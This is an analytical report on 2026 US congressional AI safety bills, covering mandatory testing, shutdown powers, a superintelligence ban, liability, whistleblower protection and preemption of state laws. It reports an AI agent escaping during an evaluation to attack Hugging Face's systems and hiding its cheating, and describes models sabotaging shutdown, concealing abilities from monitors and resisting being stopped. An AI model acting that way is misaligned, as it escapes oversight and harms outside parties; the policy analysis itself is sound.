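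The department's testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, estimate how likely the model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", and give the developer a report. A developer that didn't comply could not release the model, even as a free download, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. But to comply, a developer only has to take part and supply what the department requests. The bill doesn't set a standard the model must meet, so a developer could release a model even if the department found that it helps people build weapons.

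The bill's list of adverse incidents is very broad. It includes "a significant erosion" of healthy labor markets and any loss of control, which the bill defines loosely enough to cover a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that wrote 300 words when a user asked for 200 would technically count. This breadth does little harm in a bill meant to collect data, but the department would have to decide early which incidents were worth measuring.

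Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year until the program ended after seven years. The department would have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". This clause requires only proposals and would not let the government take over a company, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called it perhaps the most controversial.

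Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed having a spy agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), test frontier models. His Secure AI Development Act (S.5061) of July 2026 would give the NSA a working copy of each model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then share guidance on security threats, which the developer could ignore, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Developers would also have to list their models in a public register. Reporting safety incidents would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), though the bill includes a system for doing so.

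Warner's bill has no computing threshold. It covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. A board at NIST would design the tests, and it could catch a small but dangerous model that Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold would exclude. But a developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts, while under Warner's rule it might not know the law applied until it had tested the finished model. People can also modify almost any capable model, so the scope would depend heavily on how much modification the board assumed.

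King & Spalding also found that the bill has no rules for cases where the NSA is still testing on day 21 or where the company and the agency dispute the results. The Attorney General would have to give a company seven days' warning before enforcing the fine of at least $100,000 a day. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier earns about $4.6 million a day, so Warner's minimum fine would be about 2% of its revenue and Hawley and Blumenthal's more than 20%.

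In an executive order in June 2026, President Trump had already invited developers to share models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. Warner's bill set a shorter period of 21 days but made sharing compulsory. In September, Warner proposed another bill, for an AI Safety Board, with access 45 days before release. The extra time would matter especially for biological risks, because an uplift trial with novices can take many weeks.

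Compulsory testing is attractive because developers now decide which outsiders see a model and when. The British institute's trouble getting early access after the Bletchley Park summit shows that promises can be unreliable. Warner said "we cannot just leave this to the goodwill" of technology executives and compared his tests to safety standards for drugs and cars (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The drug comparison makes his July bill sound stricter than it is, since a drug company needs approval before it can sell a new drug, while an AI developer would only need to wait three weeks.

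Critics of S.2938 worry about the opposite problem, that testing will turn into regulation. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on security rules, argued in its *Review* (2025) that a duty to supply information, backed by fines, was already "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would surely grow into an active one. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding. Both descriptions are accurate. The sponsors clearly want permanent oversight to follow, and it is hard to see how the department could test every frontier model thoroughly without extra money.

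A more serious objection is that tests before release come at the wrong time for some risks. Daniel Ho of Stanford University cautioned that such testing is important "but it is not enough", Biometric Update reported. He also wanted incident reports, so that the government could keep learning after release. Other risks arise before release. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during an evaluation and used an unreleased prototype, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Warner's access period begins only when a company is preparing a release. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department could ask for information during training, but the ban on deployment doesn't cover use inside the company.

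Handing over weights is risky because each extra copy gives foreign governments another chance to steal them. The Energy Department and the NSA are used to guarding secrets, which is a decent argument for choosing them over a civilian agency, but it also means the public would probably learn little from their tests.

### Shutdown orders

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23, 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer customers an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices, and that earned at least $500 million from such systems the year before. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year and could tighten or loosen them, but the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise its thresholds.

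A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the whole system down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of these:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
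- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to respond in proportion, up to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to wait for a second, final order. The department could subpoena documents and witnesses and inspect the company's premises to check that it had obeyed. The FRONTIER Act would not give its own regulator these powers.

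Lieu argues for his bill by citing the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, which told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone worldwide, as the Office of Sen. Mark Warner described in August. The company and the government then negotiated in private for 18 days. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade rule that left it no option between inaction and a global shutdown. His bill would have companies prepare smaller steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving essential services to an older version.

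Those smaller steps are the best part of the bill, but the emergency power doesn't fit Lieu's own example. Warner's office wrote that the concern behind the June order was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way to trick a model past its safeguards. Discovering a jailbreak isn't a covered incident, so unless one of the models had also done something on the list, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have used the new power, and the administration would probably have used export controls again. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power fits better because it applies to an imminent risk, before anything has gone wrong.

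The Hugging Face attack is an even harder case. An incident counts under the Kill Switch Act only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agent was being evaluated at the time. Lieu and Moran had good reason for the exception, since testers deliberately provoke bad behavior and a company that had to report every success would soon stop looking. A government lawyer could argue that a test stops being a test once the model reaches someone else's computers, and the bill defines red-teaming as work in a "controlled environment". But "other structured testing" has no such limit. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that excludes any test affecting outside systems from the exception.

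An off switch also has physical limits, because a company can stop the copies of a model it runs itself but not copies that users have downloaded or a thief has taken. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies depend on could hurt people, so the bill tells the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. The bill also defines loss of control so broadly that a Secretary with a grudge against a company might easily find an incident to justify a shutdown. The five-day wait and the court case that follows offer some protection, but a business could lose many of its customers in that time.

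### Banning superintelligence

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). This threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act.

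The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also need to submit plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would thus put a long pause before the licensing that Sam Altman suggested to senators in 2023.

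People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

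The temporary pause might last for years if Congress underfunded the department or the Senate refused to confirm its leaders. Alternatively, a president who disliked the law could quickly staff the department with people who would write very loose rules. The sponsors have tied the length of the pause to setting up the department, which could happen whether or not anyone has learned to control the models.

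#### Would the definition work on a real model?

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. By September 23, their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

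The change from "match" to "exceeds" matters because an AI that only equaled human reasoning, usually called artificial general intelligence, would arguably be illegal under the early wording but legal under the later one.

Even the narrower wording leaves a lot open. A hypothetical model might beat nearly every professional at mathematics and programming but fail at running a small shop. Whether it exceeds human performance depends on which humans the department compares it with, since the average adult is a much lower standard than the best expert in each field. Whether it does so in "most domains" depends on how domains are defined. Its developer may be a criminal if algebra, geometry and statistics count as separate domains, but not if mathematics counts as one. American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what is forbidden, and a 20-year sentence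 would make judges examine this one closely.

The test of whether a system could disempower humanity is clearer about the harm but harder to carry out, because nobody can run the experiment and officials would have to look for warning signs instead. The bill lists these signs as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call reports include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and self-modification. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions others, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to stop the system.

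Testers can check for most of these traits, but existing models already have some of them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. The sponsors argue in their own release that AI can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would ban AI already in use. That depends on how the bill uses the list of traits. Casar described a ban on systems that display them, which would cover today's models. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and a bill that treats the traits that way might not cover today's models.

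Supporters could answer that laws often begin with a broad standard, such as "reasonable care", and leave regulators to work out the details. Until they did, the pause would depend on a number that any developer can calculate. This is a good defense of the pause, but it doesn't help much with the permanent ban, because the uncertainty would remain after the pause ended. Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence just as loosely, as AI that can work alone for long stretches, match people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. But they ask the Energy Department only to study it, so nobody would face prison for misjudging a borderline case.

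#### Is a ban worth the cost?

The main argument for a ban is that every other method depends on people being able to fix mistakes. Tests, audits and lawsuits help only if the model is still under control when the results come in. If a system might escape that control, the safe time to stop is before it exists. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors cite promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their models advanced faster than their safeguards, and complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back them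 up.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices. Casar says he is excited about medical uses too, and that the bill would not pause all AI. Many useful systems would indeed fall below 10^25 operations. But the pause would stop development of the most capable general models, even those not intended for dangerous uses, so Americans would lose some of the benefits ITIF describes.

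The dispute over China is harder to settle. ITIF argues that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, and his bill would direct the government to seek similar agreements on superintelligence. The analogy is imperfect because Reagan did not stop building American weapons before the Soviets agreed to anything, while Sanders would start the pause at once. The disagreement depends largely on whether each side expects superintelligence to be controllable. If whoever builds it can control it, stopping alone would give a rival enormous power. If nobody can, building it first brings no advantage, though an American halt would still not protect anyone from a Chinese accident. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal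 between the two countries, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsors the ban, plans a bill aimed at recursive self-improvement, one route to superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, his Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards were in place. The bill would also make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, and for AI company employees to deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards.

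Khanna's target is easier to identify than superintelligence, because investigators can look at how a company does its research and measure how much of it people still do. But a model that writes good software can help write the software for its successor, and removing that ability without making it worse at ordinary programming would be difficult. A rule against a practice, such as letting models design and train new ones without human approval, would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on models "capable of" self-improvement. Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act takes a more cautious approach to the same problem by requiring companies to disclose and audit automated AI research.

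### Lawsuits, standards and whistleblowers

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would create grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, Crowell & Moring reports. The main federal law against hacking is aimed at people who break into a computer intentionally, so it fits poorly when an agent breaks in without anyone at the company intending it to. With a clear right to sue, a company in Hugging Face's position would not need to prove that somebody at OpenAI had planned the attack.

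Liability spares Congress from guessing which precautions will work. A developer that expects to pay for break-ins will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and it knows its own systems better than any official. Lau and colleagues note that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the prospect of paying large damages might have changed that decision. Drafts of a Senate bill that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are negotiating would also make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

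Liability works least well for the most severe risks. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. Victims of a pandemic may also never be able to show which model helped to cause it. The Hawley–Murphy and Trahan bills are better suited to computer break-ins, because investigators can often trace the attack and a large company can usually afford to pay for the damage.

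Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. The bill would have NIST write standards for organizations that use AI agents. WLRN reports that the standards would cover how to find the agents running on a network, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide which uses are acceptable. A hospital that searched its network for agents might learn that one installed to schedule appointments could also read patient records.

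Few people would object to this measure, which needs no new regulator. NIST does not punish anyone for ignoring its standards, though, and its advice would go mainly to organizations that use agents, but the worst escapes of 2026 began inside the companies that built the agents. The standards could matter more combined with the liability bills, because a court could consider whether a company had followed them.

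Sen. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. It would bar employers from punishing workers who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. The last category is the important one because Congress has passed so few rules for frontier AI that a worker who could report only lawbreaking would often have nothing to report. A worker who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department took too long.

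Grassley's bill would provide the whistleblower protection that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped from their draft. Obernolte sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, which makes it more likely that they dropped the protection for procedural reasons. Protecting whistleblowers costs little, and employees may know about a danger months before an auditor arrives. Companies can reasonably worry about trade secrets, though workers would be reporting to a federal agency rather than a competitor. Whistleblowing works only if an employee has noticed the problem, and according to Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done.

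## Should federal law override state AI safety laws?

A federal law could reasonably replace state AI safety laws if its duties were at least as strong and took effect on the day the state duties ended. None of the federal proposals that override state laws outright has met both conditions. The first, in 2025, would have blocked state laws for ten years without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act would replace them with mostly stronger duties, but it could leave up to a year in which no American law requires a developer to publish a safety framework.

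Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can also decide how much states may still regulate. A federal law can set a floor, as the minimum wage does, which lets states require more but not less, or a ceiling, which bars them from adding requirements.

Whether to override state laws has shaped the main federal bills since 2025 because it gives the two sides something to trade. AI developers and most Republican sponsors want relief from state laws, while Democrats and safety groups want federal duties for developers. In the Great American AI Act, Rep. Jay Obernolte accepted real duties for developers and Rep. Lori Trahan accepted broad preemption of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the result a true compromise and therefore unpopular with everyone.

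### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ban on state AI rules to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The first text, which Tech Policy Press reproduces, would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A later wording, quoted by DLA Piper, covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" such systems once they had "entered into interstate commerce". The ban had exceptions, such as for laws that made AI easier to adopt, but it would have reached far beyond frontier models, for example to software that screens job applicants. The House passed the bill with the ban included.

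The Senate could not use the same approach because Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, and the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about other policy out of such bills. Sen. Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional funds from the federal broadband program, BEAD, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. The Senate's rules adviser accepted this version. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that only a new $500 million fund was at stake, but Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans still worried about popular internet grants.

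State legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the plan. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on state laws protecting children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt some laws, but she soon abandoned the deal. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she said Congress could not block the states until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

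On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the deal collapsed. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defense bill also failed late that year.

### The executive order and the March proposals

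Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he directed his administration to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and make states that had them ineligible for part of their remaining broadband money.
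- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

None of this repealed a state law. Lau and colleagues reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said "an executive order can't block states" and that his state would keep regulating AI. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed preemption by the communications commission. By June 2026, Broadband Breakfast described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts, although the only lawsuit over the order it mentioned was the one Colorado had threatened. Illinois legislators passed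 a frontier safety bill in 2026 despite the order. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the order "didn't achieve what a lot of companies were hoping for".

Trump's order also asked his advisers to draft a proposal to Congress that would override state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The proposal was to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI, but the order listed no exemption for safety rules for frontier models. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026.

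Blackburn released a draft that month, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts among the broader attempts at a national framework. She had helped defeat the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws before Congress had passed any of its own.

### The two House texts

Obernolte and Trahan's House discussion draft of June 2026 was much narrower than the moratorium. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what a developer does before releasing a model, including training it and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people sell and use AI.

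Still, the draft would have overridden some state rules without replacing them. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks, according to Roll Call. The draft had no equivalent requirement for training data. The line between development and use was also unclear. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to handle conversations about suicide safely seems to regulate use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

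Bullock noted that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how judges would read it. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the later bill.

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 replaced "development" with three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Unlike the June version, it has no expiry date.

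The new clause is too broad in one place and leaves a large opening in another. Its incident-reporting provision covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not just those involving frontier models or catastrophic risks. If a state required the maker of a diagnostic model to report injuries to patients, the clause could block that rule, though the state could still require hospitals to report the same injuries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, warned that drafting problems could affect laws protecting patients and consumers in this way. The sponsors could fix this by adding the word "catastrophic".

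On its face, the FRONTIER Act would let a state ban the release of a dangerous model or require that developers be able to shut a model down, since neither rule is a disclosure, audit or reporting requirement. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a shutdown rule of this kind. The act would block states from requiring outside approval before release, and companies could argue that other strict rules conflict with the federal scheme. But if California could ban a model's release and yet not require a report on it, developers would not have the single national standard the act's sponsors promise.

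### What would happen to California's incident reports?

The table shows how each proposal would affect California's rule that developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The first three proposals predate the rule, which California adopted in September 2025, so their rows show how they would have affected it had it existed.

| Proposal | Limit on states | California's duty |
|---|---|---|
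| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement of most AI laws for 10 years | Blocked |
| Senate version, June 2025 | The same, as a condition of new broadband money | Survives if California gives up the money |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | 5 years, with some laws exempt | Probably the same choice |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of grants | Survives, under threat |
| White House framework, March 2026 | On the order's terms, no laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" standard | Probably blocked |
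| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | No laws specifically regulating development, for 3 years | Blocked before a model's release; unclear afterward |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No "new" duties on three subjects | Almost certainly blocked |
| Trahan's redraft, November 2026 | No laws weaker than the federal one | Probably blocked, but California could pass a stricter one |

The executive order particularly threatens this kind of law. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment.

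Whether the June draft would override California's duty to report an incident could depend on when the incident happened. If thieves stole an unreleased model and someone was hurt as a result, a duty to report the theft would arguably regulate development, so the federal rule would replace California's. If they stole the model a week after its release, the exception for "post-deployment activities" might leave California's duty in place. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since Trahan's office listed California's frontier law among those the draft would "federalize". The difference would have mattered little to a company, because the draft's deadlines were the same as California's.

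The FRONTIER Act doesn't define the word "new" in its clause on state requirements. A court would more likely read it as "additional to the federal ones" than as "adopted after this Act", because the clause also bars states from enforcing such requirements and Trahan's office names California's law as a target. King describes the bill as overriding new state rules, which could support the second reading, and California's existing duty would then survive.

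For this one duty, the FRONTIER Act's rule is better than California's because it sets a 72-hour deadline, defines incidents more broadly, and would let California's attorney general help enforce it.

According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's redraft would override only "less stringent" state laws. If the redraft keeps the 72-hour incident-reporting deadline, it would override California's 15-day deadline. If California then adopted a 48-hour deadline, that deadline would stand. New York's law is harder to judge because its deadline is already 72 hours but its definition of an incident is narrower than the federal one. Courts would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions.

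### The case for one national rule

Obernolte, Trahan, the Trump administration and much of the AI industry favor a single standard, though they disagree about how strict it should be. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), published when the June draft came out.

King argues that overlapping state laws create duplicate paperwork and that contradictory ones could force a company to build separate products for different states or leave a state altogether, for example if one state required a model to refuse requests that another required it to answer. Conflict is not much of a problem with the frontier safety laws so far, because the California, New York and Illinois texts are so similar that a company can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest deadline and the strictest audit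 rule. In his order, Trump argued that different state rules are especially hard on start-ups, but California and New York require safety frameworks only from companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. OpenAI's position suggests that the existing laws are bearable. By June 2026 it wanted Congress to build on state measures, including the relatively strong Illinois bill, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

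The argument from interstate commerce is stronger. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules for training it affect users in Texas, who couldn't vote on them. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan add that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". This is a good reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't make the state laws unconstitutional. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states.

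Trump also argued that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and will lose if state rules slow its companies down. A state ban on releasing certain models might slow them down. But current state laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report accidents, and these requirements seem unlikely to give China an advantage.

Bullock makes the best case for federal action, arguing that states lack the staff and legal powers to do the job well. Under the Illinois bill, companies choose and pay their auditors, and no agency has explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by going easy on their clients. In California, xAI can comply by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both frameworks and auditors, and would gain experience that the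 government might need quickly if AI becomes much more dangerous. He admits that this depends on the department doing a decent job, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

But this is an argument for a federal law, and Congress could pass one without overriding the states. Bullock himself treats preemption as a concession made to get the federal system, and he thought the concession in the June draft was too large.

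### The case for leaving states free

Most Democrats, many state officials of both parties and most AI safety groups oppose broad preemption. Their simplest argument is that Congress has not acted. Rep. Ted Lieu, who wants federal rules, told reporters that until Congress can pass them, "you're going to have to have states do this". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother in a group of parents whose children died after online harms, said the moratorium would have given AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

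Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can point to the missing federal rules in their bill, but those rules would take effect later than the preemption of state laws. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a safety framework, while the House text doesn't delay the clause on state laws. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its framework requirement up to a year before the federal one began. Licensed verification would take even longer, since Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that market to take years to develop. The sponsors could close the gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement takes effect.

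States can also try out ideas that Congress later adopts. Bullock found that the June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53, so without the state law there might have been much less for Obernolte and Trahan to agree on. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum standards into the maximum while the technology is changing quickly. Congress could set stricter standards later, but it has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. The June draft at least had a three-year limit, which would have forced Congress to revisit the question, though companies would not have known which rules would apply in the fourth year.

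A federal rule might also fail after it has replaced the state ones. The First Amendment argument in Trump's order would threaten federal disclosure duties as much as state ones, since the amendment binds Congress too. If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules but left its preemption clause in place, neither federal nor state law would require reporting. A hostile administration could achieve nearly the same result by not enforcing the law. The sponsors have partly guarded against that by letting state attorneys general sue, but the attorneys general could enforce only the federal rules, however weak the Commerce Department had made them.

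A federal floor, such as the one Trahan is reportedly considering, would remove most of these problems. If the federal duties proved weak, states could add to them. But developers would lose most of what they hoped to gain, because any state could still go further.

The alternative is what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which each federal duty replaces only the matching state duty. He called this "a very reasonable compromise" and expected most of the AI safety community to support it or stay neutral. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this, and according to King, Bullock has since called the Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". It would come closer if the sponsors limited incident reporting to catastrophic risks and kept the state laws in force until the federal duties began. Developers would still get the uniform rules they want with both changes.

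## How far have the bills got, and why has none on frontier AI passed?

Neither chamber of Congress had passed a bill on the safety of frontier models by December 5, 2026. Committees had approved several milder bills, most of which would fund research or have NIST write voluntary standards. No bill aimed at frontier developers had reached a committee vote, and the Senate's main talks on such a bill stalled in September. Senators disagreed about who should be able to stop a dangerous model and what should happen to state laws, and President Trump preferred to deal with AI companies through executive orders and a voluntary accord.

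### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Introduced | Committee vote | Floor vote | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S.3312) | November 2023 | Approved, July 2024 | None | No |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S.4178) | April 2024 | Approved, July 2024 | None | No |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | September 2024 | Approved, September 2024 | None | No |
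| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | December 2024 | None | None | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | January 2025 | Approved | Passed both chambers | May 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) | September 2025 | None | None | No |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | June 2026 | Approved 29–0, June 2026 | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | None | None | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | None | None | No |
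| Secure AI Development Act (S.5061) | July 2026 | None | None | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | None | None | No |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | September 2026 | None | Cruz blocked a request to pass it | No |

The only law in the table is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images. Sens. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, and the House passed it by 409 to 2. Congress has also put AI provisions into the annual defense act. Those it passed in December 2025 include rules for how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, but no safety duties for the companies that build it.

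On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, several of them based on the draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Eight were approved unanimously, and the other two each had one vote against them. The count of ten comes from the committee's record; Saxena counted 11 and dated the votes to July.

H.R. 9363, the bill most relevant to safety, would write the Commerce Department's AI testing center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. Committee members added two tasks related to loss of control: developing standards for AI agents and assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Obernolte proposed raising the budget to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he acknowledged that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. Another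 of the ten bills would have NIST collect voluntary reports of flaws in AI systems.

According to the committee's summaries, none of the ten bills would require a frontier developer to do anything, which helps explain the lopsided votes. The votes also aren't a strong sign that the bills will become law. The same committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024 (Hendrix 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Two of them, on shared computing for researchers and on AI education, had to go through the committee again in 2026 because the previous Congress ended before they became law.

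Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. The bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but by then Trahan was rewriting it without Obernolte's agreement. In late November, Obernolte and other House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress arrived on January 3, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. News coverage through December 4 mentions no hearing or vote on the bill. That day, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law.

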